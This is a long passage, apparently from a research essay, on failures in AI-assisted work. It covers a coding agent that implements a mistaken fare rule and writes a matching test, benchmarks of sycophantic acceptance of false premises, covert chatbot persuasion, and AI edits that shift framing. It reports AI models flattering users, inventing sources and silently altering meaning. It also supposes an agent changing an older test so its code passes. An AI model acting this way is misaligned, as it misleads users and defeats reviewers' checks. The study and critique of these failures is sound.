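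Most of these studies use AIDev, a collection of pull requests mainly from 2025, so they may not describe the newest agents well.

### When the bug report is wrong

All five layers can approve a change that does exactly what somebody mistakenly asked for. Suppose that under the city's fare rules, a €2 ticket covers every bus a passenger boards within 90 minutes of the first. An employee misremembers the rule and files a bug report about a passenger who boarded buses at 22:00, 23:00 and 23:45 and had to pay twice. The employee writes in the report that the 90 minutes should restart whenever a passenger changes buses.

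The original program was right. It charged no extra fare under this condition:

*boarding time − time of first boarding ≤ 90 minutes*

A coding agent reads the report and changes the condition to:

*boarding time − time of previous boarding ≤ 90 minutes*

| Boarding | Minutes since first boarding | Minutes since previous boarding | Original fare | New fare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22:00 | – | – | €2 | €2 |
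| 23:00 | 60 | 60 | €0 | €0 |
| 23:45 | 105 | 45 | €2 | €0 |
| Total | | | €4 | €2 |

The agent also writes a test, based on the bug report, to check that this passenger pays €2, and the new program passes it. The code compiles, and the type checker accepts it because both versions subtract one time from another. The older tests cover only trips with a single change of bus, for which both versions give the same fare. The scanner finds no security weakness. The human reviewer compares the code with the bug report and sees that they match. But a passenger can now travel all night for €2 by boarding another bus at least every 90 minutes.

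The test repeats the claim in the bug report, so it isn't the independent evidence it appears to be. A colleague who wrote a test from the fare rules would have expected €4, and the new program would have failed it. The program might also have failed an older test of the 90-minute limit. But the agent could then have changed that test to match the report, and a reviewer who believed the report would have had no reason to object.

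Tests for real software often have this narrow purpose. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that programmers write the tests in a pull request to validate a specific change, and that the problem description, the code and the tests do not always match. A reviewer can notice a mismatch, but the fare example has none, because the agent based both the code and the test on the same mistaken report.

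### Do coding agents question a request?

Dasu and colleagues tested how AI models respond to impossible programming requests. Some requests named a package or feature that doesn't exist. Others asked for something mathematically impossible, such as using a fixed amount of memory to count exactly how many different items appear in a data stream, however many there are. Across 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download, 54% of answers contained code that relied on something non-existent or impossible. Only 31% refused or pointed out the problem, and most of the rest worked around it legitimately, for example by correcting a misspelled package name.

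Automated checks would catch many of these failures, but the rate depends heavily on what was wrong with the request. When a request named something that doesn't exist, about 79% of the faulty answers would have failed during installation, import or compilation. When a request was theoretically impossible, only about 5% would have failed then. Another 80% could have run normally, with the error only in what the code or explanation claimed to achieve. In one such answer, a model supported its code with an invented quotation from an Intel manual.

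In this test, larger models were much better at recognising theoretical impossibilities, which automated checks rarely catch. The failure rate on those requests fell from 84% among the smallest models to 32% among the largest, but for non-existent packages and features it fell only from 88% to 61%. Dasu and colleagues did not test the leading closed models.

The wording of the request also mattered. Models gave faulty answers to 43% of requests that sounded like questions from a learner but 64% of those that sounded like routine documentation work, and bug reports usually sound like routine work too.

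Other benchmarks test whether agents ask about unclear requests. *ClarEval* (2026) takes a well-defined task, such as adding up the even numbers in a list, and removes information that the agent would need to ask for. *CONTRA* (2026) reports that methods that let the model decide whether to ask often miss necessary questions, and that an agent may silently pick one plausible interpretation. But *Asking What Matters* (2026) points out that too many questions waste the user's time and can add irrelevant information.

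The fare request was clear and feasible, so an agent could notice the mistake only by consulting the fare rules or asking why the program had used the first boarding time. *SWE-Clar* (2026) comes closer to testing whether an agent would catch such a mistake, because it lets the agent question a simulated client before writing any software. But the client answers from a complete set of requirements that the benchmark treats as correct, so an agent could get a perfect score without having to tell a client that they were wrong.

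### Requirements review and design review

Software teams have long had other reviews for questions like these. In a requirements review, programmers and the people who will use or pay for the software examine what it should do. In a design review, engineers examine how they plan to build it. Both normally happen before anyone writes the code, when the plan is still easy to change. At a requirements review, somebody from the fares office could have pointed out the mistake about the 90 minutes within seconds.

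Teams on large projects are more likely to hold design reviews than a team fixing a small bug, but these reviews don't find everything. The company that Mäntylä and Lassenius studied reviewed its designs before coding, and its programmers still found design problems during code review.

Nobody appears to have measured how often AI-written changes go through requirements or design review. Pull requests are a poor source for this because the discussion may happen earlier, in a meeting or a planning document. *VeeReview* (2026) gets closer than most studies by using the V-model, which pairs each stage of building software with a way to verify it, such as requirements with acceptance tests and individual functions with unit tests. It classifies the evidence at each level in AI-written pull requests and compares it with the evidence in matched human-written ones. But an acceptance test can repeat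 a mistaken requirement, as the agent's test did in the fare example.

The code reviewer may be the only person left who could question the premise of a change, and understanding why somebody wants a change is already the main difficulty of code review. One developer told Bacchelli and Bird that the hardest part was "understanding the reason of the change". Reviewers at Microsoft went to talk to the author in person in 20% to 40% of cases. When an agent wrote the code, its explanation may just repeat the bug report, so the reviewer has to find the person who made the request.

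*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that coding agents replace human inspection, and cites evidence that human reviewers at Microsoft rarely found deep errors in logic. That is a reasonable argument for letting agents do more of the bug-finding, but a weaker one for removing people altogether, because an agent that checks the new fare calculation against the bug report will reach the same conclusion as the human reviewer did.

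## How often do AI models accept a false premise, and who notices?

The coding agent in the fare example never questioned the bug report's mistaken claim about the 90 minutes. Researchers have measured how often language models make this kind of mistake by asking them questions that contain false assumptions.

### Presupposition and accommodation

A presupposition is something that a sentence takes for granted. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) gives the example "Why did Justice Ginsburg dissent from the Supreme Court's same-sex marriage decision?" The question presupposes that Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented, but she joined the majority in that case, *Obergefell v. Hodges*.

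Listeners usually accept a presupposition without comment, which linguists call accommodation. If a colleague mentions having to pick up a sister from the airport, listeners assume the sister exists. The colleague is almost certainly right, and questioning every assumption would make conversation impractical. Accommodation causes problems when the speaker is wrong and the listener either doesn't know it or, as with the question about Moses and the Ark, doesn't stop to think.

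In the human writing that language models learn from, people mostly answer questions as asked, so models may pick up the same habit. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (Wang, Shwartz and Gonen, 2026) cites work by Cheng, Hawkins and Jurafsky that uses accommodation to explain why models fail to challenge harmful beliefs.

Training on people's approval can make a model more likely to accept a false premise. Developers typically ask people to compare answers, then train the model to produce the kind they prefer. Someone who believes that Ginsburg dissented may prefer an explanation of why she did to a correction. A model trained on many such choices can become sycophantic, meaning that it tends to agree with users even when they are wrong. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (Davide and Collovà, 2026) credits Sharma and colleagues with tracing sycophancy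 to these preference data.

Other kinds of training can increase or reduce sycophancy. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (Kumar and Chopra, 2026) cites one study in which training on artificial examples reduced it, and another in which training models to be warmer made them agree more with incorrect beliefs.

### How benchmarks measure premise acceptance

Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Judge Before Answer*, describe one way to plant a false premise, using questions about images:

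1. A model picks out a fact from an image, such as the colour of a bus.
2. A second model replaces the fact with a false one, so that a red bus becomes blue.
3. The second model writes a question that mentions the false fact in passing and asks about something else, such as how many people are boarding the blue bus.
4. It also writes a control question that mentions the true fact.

Researchers then put the questions to the models they are testing, and a judge, usually another model, scores the answers. *Legal LLM Hallucination* shows why the scoring needs at least three categories. Asked the Ginsburg question, a model could answer that she wanted to leave marriage policy to the states, which accepts the premise. It could also refuse to discuss court opinions without a citation, which avoids the error but leaves the user believing that she dissented. Only an answer that corrects the premise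 passes every part of the test.

The control questions show whether a model can tell false premises from true ones. Without them, a model that objected to everything would get a perfect score. BullshitBench, a popular test of whether models recognise nonsense, has this weakness. All 100 of its prompts are nonsense, including 15 about law and 15 about medicine, according to the project's description, *bullshit benchmark*.

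According to Arena, three judge models sort the answers on BullshitBench into clear pushback, partial recognition and accepted nonsense. *BullshitBench v2* (2026), a critique of the benchmark, argues that this method confuses noticing nonsense with refusing to engage with it. The objection has some force, because a model can point out a problem and still try to help. But the judges are instructed to consider whether the user would still believe the premise after reading the answer, and that matters more to anyone who relies on the answer.

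### How recent models score

*Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) reports the largest of these tests, which covers about 13,000 claims on health, science and general knowledge. Each claim appears in five requests, which differ in how strongly they assume it is true. The examples below are invented and use the false claim that antibiotics cure colds.

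| Strength of the presupposition | Example |
|---|---|
| Neutral | Do antibiotics cure colds? |
| Mild | I think antibiotics cure colds. Is that right? |
| Unequivocal | What evidence shows that antibiotics cure colds? |
| Writing request | Write an article about how antibiotics cure colds. |
| Writing demand | Write an article proving that antibiotics cure colds, and cite medical studies. |

The researchers found that reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, questioned false claims only slightly more often. With reasoning switched on, the models failed to challenge from 26% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) to 42% (GPT-OSS 20B, a small open model from OpenAI) of false claims, averaged over the five wordings. For the writing demands, the range was 37% to 70%.

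These rates may be higher than ordinary users would see, because most of the claims came from a game that rewarded people for writing misleading ones. Models also wrote most of the requests.

Some claims in the set were partly true. The correct response to these was neutral, and the reasoning models gave it only 4% to 18% of the time. Reasoning made most models worse at this because it led to firmer answers in both directions. The scores may be too harsh, since an answer that separated the true part of a claim from the false part might have counted as agreement or disagreement. Still, premises in real briefs and policy memos are often partly true, and a yes-or-no answer may hide the part that a reviewer should question.

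In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) audited the small on-device language model that Apple makes available to app developers. They asked it 110 questions with false premises, such as questions about the properties of things that don't exist. The model confidently answered 69.1% of them as if the premise were true. The rates for three other small models were much lower, at 26.4% for Gemma-3-4B, 12.7% for Llama-3.2-3B and 7.3% for Ministral-3B.

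Apple's model refused 18.4% of ordinary requests to summarise a text, while the other three refused none, so it wasn't just answering everything. It also answered nearly all of the 150 control questions, so the failure was specific to false premises. However, Apple's model ran on a laptop with a fixed answer format, while the others ran on a hosted service, and this difference may explain part of the gap.

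Rates from different benchmarks are not comparable. Gemini 2.5 Pro is far more capable than Ministral-3B but had a much higher failure rate, probably because its benchmark had harder questions. A claim that "AI models accept X% of false premises" means little without a description of the test.

In Anthropic's own false-premise test, Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected 56.7% of the false premises, Claude Opus 4.6 76.0% and Claude Mythos Preview 80.0%, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*. Opus 4.7 scored 77.2%, according to *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026). Anthropic had made the test harder, so these scores can't be used to measure progress since its earlier versions.

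Results on BullshitBench, which gives models nonsense prompts, suggest progress. Until the third quarter of 2025, models from every company accepted these prompts at least half the time, according to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*. Claude models then began to push back more than 70% of the time.

None of these scores describes the newest models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, lists no separate false-premise test, and neither does the September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The September card reports that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It was more likely to state things it knew to be false when it was instructed to and judged the harm to be low. So newer models may not be better at challenging premises, even if they know more.

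### Wording and source

A model can be much more likely to accept the same falsehood when it appears in passing. Davide and Collovà tested Minerva-7B, a small Italian model, on 25 facts and presented a false version of each in five ways. The model accepted the falsehood for 18 of the 25 facts when the prompt took it for granted and asked about something else, but for only one to four when the prompt stated it and then asked for the truth.

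This fits the larger study, where models agreed with false claims least often when the user simply asked whether the claims were true. The official in the night-bus example might have received a better memo by first asking whether the bus had increased crime.

Davide and Collovà found that Minerva sometimes gave the false answer even though its internal activity contained traces of the true one. When they blocked the internal signal for the false word, the model gave the correct answer in 11 of 25 such cases. Blocking a random signal never helped. This is a small experiment on a weak model, but it suggests that giving a model more knowledge won't always make it correct the user.

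False premises can also come from documents. Kumar and Chopra asked eight models trivia questions and added a note saying that a "verified source" gave a different answer. The note changed 45% to 88% of the previously correct answers from seven of the models, including GPT-5.4 and Grok-4.20. Gemini-3.1-Pro was the exception.

Most of the models deferred more often to the supposed source than to a user who claimed to be an expert. In three open models, Kumar and Chopra could also greatly reduce deference to sources with much less effect on deference to users, and vice versa. Training a model to defer less to users may therefore do little to make it question a web page or an uploaded report.

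### The cost of challenging too much

Telling a model to check every premise can make its answers to ordinary questions worse. Wang and colleagues tested several methods of this kind on questions with true and false premises. The methods that did best on false premises tended to do worst on true ones, because they rejected many correct assumptions.

The models' main difficulty was deciding whether a premise was true. Wang and colleagues gave them individual premises to check, so the models did not have to find the premises themselves. With web search, Gemini-3-Flash rejected 93.7% of the false premises in a test of simple facts but also rejected 23.7% of the true ones. On questions about cancer, it rejected 96% of the false premises and 69% of the true ones.

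Wang and colleagues examined 100 real questions to chatbots and found false premises in about 13%. The table applies that share to 1,000 questions, assuming one premise per question.

| | Simple facts | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| False premises the model would reject (out of 130) | 122 | 125 |
| True premises the model would reject (out of 870) | 206 | 600 |
| Share of its objections that would be right | 37% | 17% |

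Users would soon learn to ignore these objections, much as a law clerk might ignore citation software that kept flagging real cases. Patients may hold more false beliefs about cancer than chatbot users do about everyday subjects, but even if half of the cancer questions had false premises, about 42% of the objections would be wrong.

Wang and colleagues combined the scores for both types of question, each on a scale from 1 to 5, into an overall score:

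*overall score = 0.13 × score on false-premise questions + 0.87 × score on ordinary questions*

By this measure, simply asking the question worked best, although models asked this way rarely rejected a false premise. A method that scores a full point higher on false-premise questions is worse overall if it scores more than 0.15 points lower on ordinary ones.

The formula treats both mistakes as equally harmful, which is questionable because an unnecessary correction may only annoy the user, while an answer based on a false premise about cancer could lead a patient to refuse treatment. If accepting a false premise did seven times as much harm as an unnecessary correction, gaining one point on false-premise questions would be worth losing one point on ordinary questions. So how readily a model should object depends on what people use it for.

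### Mistaken premises in law and medicine

People without lawyers are especially likely to give a model a mistaken legal premise. They may leave out important facts or rely on popular misconceptions about the law. Roughly three-quarters of the 20 million civil cases filed each year in American state courts involve at least one party without a lawyer, according to *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (Lou and Shin, 2026).

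Lou and Shin argue that legal benchmarks miss this problem because experts prepare the questions, removing irrelevant details and putting the facts in order. A model that scores well on these questions may still fail to correct a tenant's misunderstanding. They think models will probably accept users' mistaken legal premises and build on them. They infer this from how these users write and how models respond to incomplete information, but they did not measure how often it happens.

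Lou and Shin cite a study in which models, 41.1% of the time, filled in details the user had omitted and didn't say so. In another study they cite, training models to reason made them 24% worse, on average, at declining to answer when they couldn't answer properly. This is compatible with the finding that reasoning models challenge slightly more false claims, since reasoning also made those models less likely to give a neutral answer.

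A false legal premise may also have once been true. *Legal LLM Hallucination* includes a question about whether the "undue burden" test for abortion restrictions still applies in 2026. The Supreme Court abandoned that test in 2022, but a model's training data contain decades of decisions and articles that treat it as good law. Someone who cites one of those decisions to show that the test applies would be citing a real case that says so.

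*Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) describes a way to test models on misleading legal documents. A model rewrites a legal passage to make the reader likely to reach the wrong answer, for example by changing when a law took effect or where it applies. The passage must not state the wrong answer directly. A lawyer faces something similar when an opponent's brief describes the law misleadingly, but the lawyer knows the opponent wants to win.

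In medicine, a patient might ask which painkillers to take "now that treatment is no longer possible", when several treatments are still available. Even an accurate list of painkillers could then do serious harm. Specialised training may not solve this. Without outside documents, a model trained for clinical use rejected 95% of the false premises in the cancer test but accepted only 31% of the true ones.

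### Who notices?

The person who asked the question is poorly placed to notice that the answer rests on a false premise, because they supplied the premise and probably believe it. They may even trust the answer more because it agrees with them. Lou and Shin point out that people without lawyers are the most likely to cause such errors and the least able to detect them.

The text of an incorrect answer usually doesn't look suspicious either. Pandey and colleagues trained software to separate the Apple model's correct and incorrect answers using 15 visible features, including length, readability, hedging and stated confidence. Given one correct and one incorrect answer, the software would identify the incorrect one about 55% of the time, barely better than chance. Only 108 of the 3,019 answers concerned false premises, and the study did not test human readers. A reader who knew the subject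 could do better by judging the content.

Asking the model the same question several times can help. Pandey and colleagues withheld answers when the model's attempts disagreed, which cut its confident answers to false-premise questions from 75% to 3%. This works well when the model invents a different answer each time, but would work less well if a premise led it to the same wrong conclusion on every attempt.

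A cite-checker can confirm every source in an answer and still miss a false premise. Suppose a tenant asks a model how to recover a deposit "since the lease ended in June". The model quotes the state's deposit law correctly and cites two real, supporting cases. But the lease renewed automatically in June and is still running, so the landlord doesn't owe the deposit yet. The cite-checker would find nothing wrong, because the claim that the lease ended has no citation to check. The landlord's lawyer, who has the lease, would probably notice the mistake immediately.

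A false premise sometimes produces an error that a cite-checker can catch. Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 answers in which two models had supported false claims. About 12% contained fabricated evidence, almost always because the user had asked for writing that supported the claim. In 43%, the models had chosen favourable evidence, left out contrary evidence or misrepresented facts. A cite-checker who looked up the sources would find the fabrications and some of the misrepresentations, but not a one-sided selection of accurate facts.

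These benchmarks test models, so they can't show how often a law clerk, journal reviewer or programmer would notice a false premise in an AI-written document. The scoring is also much easier than real review. In the study of reasoning models, the judge received the claim in question and only had to decide whether the answer agreed with it. A reviewer has to find the doubtful claim among many sound ones and then work out whether it is true, which is where the models that Wang and colleagues tested went wrong.

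The Moses experiments showed that people can miss a false premise even after a warning. A rough calculation suggests why reviewers might not look for one. If 13% of questions contain a false premise and models fail to challenge 26% to 42% of them, between 3% and 5% of answers rest on a false premise. If, as in the earlier example based on Lijo's model, an error takes ten minutes to repair now or ten hours to deal with later, checking an answer for false premises is worthwhile only if it takes less than about 20 to 30 minutes on average. The landlord's lawyer could do that by opening the lease, but a clerk could not establish what caused an accident that quickly.

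## Does writing with AI shift framing and opinion without anyone noticing?

A user can pass a false premise to the model by asking a loaded question, and the model can also influence the user. In the night-bus example, the official never decided to ask whether the city should keep the service, but that question ended up in the final memo. The official might have come to agree with the memo while editing it. Some researchers have tested whether a biased model changes its users' opinions, and others have studied how ordinary AI editing affects the emphasis and certainty of a text.

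### Experiments with biased autocomplete

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users’ Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The rest had an assistant, running on OpenAI's early GPT-3 model, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made the assistant argue for social media with half of this group and against it with the other half.

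People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as people writing alone to argue, in a given sentence, that social media is good. In a survey afterwards, 45% of them said it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. An assistant that opposed social media shifted both the writing and the survey answers the other way by similar amounts, so the shift was caused by the assistant's lean and not just by having an assistant.

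The fastest writers were the most affected, perhaps because some paid participants accepted suggestions to finish sooner. But the assistant also influenced people who spent four to six minutes on their five sentences. On average, participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested words.

Several of the same researchers followed this with two more experiments, published in March 2026, for which they had registered their plans in advance. Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026), in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, tested 2,582 people in all. Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, describes the first experiment, in which 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardised testing in education:

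- one group wrote alone;
- another saw suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, all favouring standardised tests, and could accept them with the tab key;
- a third had no autocomplete but read a list of the AI's arguments before starting.

Everyone then answered a survey that mixed the question about testing with unrelated ones. On a five-point scale, people who used the biased autocomplete ended up almost half a point closer to the position it promoted than people who wrote alone. The list of arguments had a weaker effect. Williams-Ceci and colleagues conclude that the autocomplete works partly by leading people to put the views it suggests into their own writing. That is plausible, but autocomplete also differs from a list in timing, since each argument appears just as the writer is deciding what to say next.

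About 30% of the people with autocomplete accepted none of its suggestions, but their opinions still shifted. They may have absorbed the arguments by reading them, or restated them in their own words. In the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions. If the same was true here, those who accepted none probably started further from the assistant's position, so comparing them with the control group would understate how far they moved.

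The second experiment measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote. Each person wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Some had suggestions from GPT-4, which leaned liberal on some topics and conservative on others. Their opinions moved towards the position in the suggestions, while the control group's did not. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* reports that the shift appeared on every topic. Telling people about the bias before or after they wrote did not reduce the shift.

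In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view," and the assistant proposed that the death penalty should be illegal "because it violates the Eighth Amendment", which bans cruel and unusual punishment. A cite-checker could ask for authority for that legal claim, but would have had nothing to look up if the assistant had only called the death penalty cruel.

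The researchers deliberately made the assistants one-sided. In the 2023 experiment, independent raters judged that 86% of the assistant's full-sentence suggestions supported the intended side. A commercial assistant would rarely be so consistent. Williams-Ceci and colleagues measured opinions only shortly after the writing task, and their experiments can't show why opinions changed. People may have adjusted their views to match what they had written, inferred their views from it, or had the assistant's arguments fresh in mind.

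Writers don't always adopt the slant of a model's suggestions. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026) describes mixed findings on whether models pass gender bias to the people who write with them. It cites an experiment in which co-written stories remained stereotypical even when the model suggested words that went against the stereotype.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

A much longer experiment found a much smaller effect. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built their own chatbot and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups:

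- 1,422 people used a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone;
- 1,106 people used an unmodified chatbot;
- 632 people used the unmodified chatbot for eight weeks, then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

The covert chatbot could mention basic income at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only when the subject fitted naturally. Participants earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations, but they chose what to discuss.

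Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale (0.034 standard deviations), while the single open conversation moved it by 0.49 points (0.36 standard deviations). When Velez and colleagues treated one survey question as a hypothetical ballot, the covert chatbot changed 1% of votes and the open conversation changed 21%.

The covert effect may be even smaller than it looks. The 95% confidence interval for the 1-point change in votes runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the change could easily be zero. The shift on the full set of questions was statistically significant only in a one-sided test, which tests only for movement in the expected direction. The researchers had planned that test in advance.

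Most people in the covert group didn't see much of the argument. Velez and colleagues had expected nearly all of them to encounter it, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added suggested conversation topics and an economic news story to the chatbot for all three groups. By the end, 60% of the covert group had seen at least one mention of basic income, but the chatbot had raised the subject in only about 3.4% of their conversations.

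### Why the results differ

The effect in the first autocomplete experiment, almost half a point, is close to the 0.49 points from the open conversation, although the questions were different. In both cases, the researchers chose the topic, exposed everyone in the group to the arguments, and asked for their opinions soon afterwards.

Before the main experiment, Velez and colleagues also ran a pilot that falls between the two designs. They paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had hidden instructions either to argue that social media is good for mental health or to give a balanced account.

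| | Biased autocomplete, first experiment | Covert chatbot, social media pilot | Covert chatbot, basic income | Open conversation, basic income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Write an essay | Discuss a set topic | Use the chatbot for anything | Discuss a set topic |
| Contact with the argument | Throughout the essay | Whenever social media came up | Brief mentions, which 40% of people never saw | Throughout the conversation |
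| When opinions were measured | After writing | While the instructions were active | After eight weeks | After the conversation |
| Shift | Almost 0.5 points | 0.17 standard deviations | 0.05 points (0.03 standard deviations) | 0.49 points (0.36 standard deviations) |

The pilot's effect of 0.17 standard deviations is about five times the main covert effect and close to the roughly 0.2 that Jakesch and colleagues found when people wrote about social media. Both experiments hid the assistant's instructions, so concealment alone doesn't explain why eight weeks of mentions had so little effect. A hidden slant can shift people's opinions when they have to spend time on a topic.

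How much of the gap comes from people not hearing the argument? The covert instructions raised the share of people who had at least one conversation arguing the assigned side by 51 percentage points. If the instructions affected only people who had such a conversation, the effect on them was:

*effect on people reached = average effect ÷ increase in share reached = 0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations*

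That is twice the average effect but a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The delay before the final survey may explain some of the remaining difference. Among people who had discussed a suitable subject within 24 hours of that survey, the equivalent estimate was 0.14. The covert argument was also shorter, with a median of 54 words in conversations that mentioned basic income, compared with 212 in the open conversation. These explanations are tentative, because people who discussed the economy just before the survey may differ from the others.

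More mentions alone might not have helped. Participants whose earlier conversations offered the most openings (the top third) later had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the bottom third, but their opinions shifted no more than the bottom third's did.

The effect of a covert argument can also fade. In the pilot, it had fallen from 0.17 to 0.10 standard deviations three weeks after the main survey. About nine weeks after the instructions ended, it was 0.03, too small to distinguish from zero. Nobody knows whether the opinions of the people who wrote about standardised testing also reverted.

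The autocomplete experiments are probably the closer comparison for a lawyer writing a brief or an official writing a memo. These writers may spend hours with a model on a single subject, and their text goes to other people before any change of opinion has time to fade. But professionals often know more about the subject than the participants did, and a lawyer's side of the argument is fixed in advance.

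### What ordinary AI assistance does to a text

Those experiments used models with a planned bias. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude, DeepSeek and ChatGPT without a planned bias. In the main study, 1,501 British adults each rated their agreement with three political proposals, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph on each proposal. A model then wrote its own version from the rating, the reasons or the paragraph, and the participant could edit it until it reflected their opinion.

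More than 10,000 other people then read the paragraphs without knowing which ones AI had helped to write. They rated the writers of the AI-assisted paragraphs 4.5 points more extreme in their opinions and 7.8 points more confident on a 100-point scale. These writers also seemed more optimistic, less angry and better educated. All three models generally changed readers' impressions in the same direction.

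The changes were largest when the model had only the writer's rating or list of reasons. In those cases, readers' scores, out of 100 for each quality, changed by an average of about 10 points. They still changed by an average of 4.8 points when the model rewrote a full paragraph the writer had drafted.

A more confident paragraph can still be faithful to the writer's opinion. Writers preferred the AI version in 63% of cases, and in about half of those they said it expressed their opinion better than their own paragraph. Some people may understate their views when they write without help. But most writers said they did not want AI to make their political views seem more extreme, and the AI versions they approved did.

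In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness and let 55 of them use a model. The share of essays that took no side was 69% higher among those who relied on it heavily than among those who had no access. Participants chose how much to use the model, so people with weaker opinions may have been more likely to let it write the essay.

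The two findings are compatible. Röttger and colleagues gave the model an opinion to argue for, while many heavy users in the second study had a model write most of an answer to an open question. A model might strengthen an opinion it is given and take no clear side when it is given none. Either way, a reader would get a misleading impression of what the writer thinks.

Abdulhai and colleagues also studied how models edit a user's complete draft. They had three models revise 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars, using an expert's comments. They compared the results with the students' own revisions by converting each text into numbers that represent its meaning. The students made small changes in varied directions, while the models made larger changes in a common direction. Measures like this can also pick up differences in wording, but the examples show changes in meaning.

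One student argued that the benefits of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks, so "perhaps America is not ready". Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, was told to correct only the grammar. It dropped "perhaps" and wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which reverses the student's reason. Its version still concluded that America was not ready, so a careful reader could notice that the argument no longer made sense.

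Another edit would be much harder to spot. The student had listed four objections to self-driving cars before concluding that the benefits outweighed them. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model told to make general improvements to the essay, replaced the objections with a remark that the technology was imperfect and needed development and regulation. The conclusion stayed the same and the new text contained no obvious error, but readers would no longer learn what the objections were.

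In general revisions, the models also increased positive language by 37% to 54% and negative language by 24% to 38%, while the students usually changed each by less than 5%. These increases would make an essay livelier without clearly favouring either side, so a change in emotional tone doesn't always change an essay's slant.

AI assistance may also change peer reviews. Detection software classified 21% of the reviews for the 2026 ICLR conference as AI-generated, although the conference's rules prohibited such reviews. Abdulhai and colleagues found that AI-generated reviews gave scores about a point higher on average than human reviews of the same papers, and put less weight on clarity and significance. Some of this difference may arise because reviewers who leave the work to a model differ from those who don't.

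### Slant from the choice of sources

A model can write a slanted summary even if it describes every source accurately. In *Writing literature reviews with AI*, Lahlou, Gouttebroze and colleagues (2026) started with 280 papers about changing food systems, a subject they knew well. They had a model write one review from papers it had selected and another from papers researchers had selected. The prompt was the same, but only about 20% of the selected papers overlapped.

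The review based on the model's selection was mainstream, technocratic and politically neutral. The one based on the researchers' selection was critical and discussed power more, partly because it drew on more work from outside the dominant Western research community. Nobody had asked for either slant, and refining the prompt made the difference larger.

This was a qualitative comparison on one topic, so it can't show how often the problem occurs. The human selection also produced a slant, so it isn't a neutral standard for judging the model's. But the comparison shows why checking citations may not help, since a cite-checker could confirm every reference in both reviews without learning that a different selection would have led to a different account of the field.

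### Changes in certainty

One word can change how certain a claim sounds. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (Kaliutau, 2026) gives the example of changing "roughly 1.5 percent" water to "exactly 1.5 percent". A true value of 1.49% fits the first statement but contradicts the second. The paper cites a study that found that certainty changed when models summarised or rewrote clinical, legal and scientific text.

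People made similar changes long before ChatGPT. In a 2014 study of news about health research, which Kaliutau also cites, 81% of news stories overstated a causal claim when the university's press release did, compared with 18% when it did not. An overstatement that an AI model adds to a summary could spread the same way.

Kaliutau tested whether AI reviewers notice such changes, using 80 short passages that each had one planted change, such as "some" becoming "all". In one version, the rest of the passage stayed the same. In another, a model rewrote everything except the altered sentence. Four models then compared each version with the original and judged whether the meaning was the same. The table shows how often they wrongly approved the altered text.

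| AI reviewer | Only the planted change | Rest of passage rewritten | Rewritten, with a checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 45% | 79% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16% | 78% | 1% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1% | 35% | 0% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0% | 23% | 0% |

The planted change was identical in each case, but all four models were much more likely to approve it when other sentences had changed too. The checklist of changes to look for, including changes in certainty, frequency and scope, greatly reduced the errors. It might also make a model reject legitimate rewrites, but the experiment barely tested this because its acceptable texts differed from the originals only by a heading.

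Sometimes a reviewer noticed the change and approved it anyway. DeepSeek's model described one as a "minor 'often' to 'always' shift" and accepted the passage, but rejected the same passage when it had the checklist. A reviewer like this needs a clearer standard for what counts as a change of meaning more than it needs to get better at noticing changes.

### Errors in long delegated editing

Framing drift differs from the gradual damage that can occur when a model edits a document many times. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes a test in which models changed a document and then reversed the change. For example, a model might split a list of expenses by department and then merge it again. If the model made no errors, the final list would contain the same information as the original.

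After 20 delegated steps, strong models had lost roughly 19% to 34% of the content's accuracy. If *r* is the share lost at each step and the losses are steady, the share remaining after 20 steps is:

*share remaining = (1 − r)²⁰*

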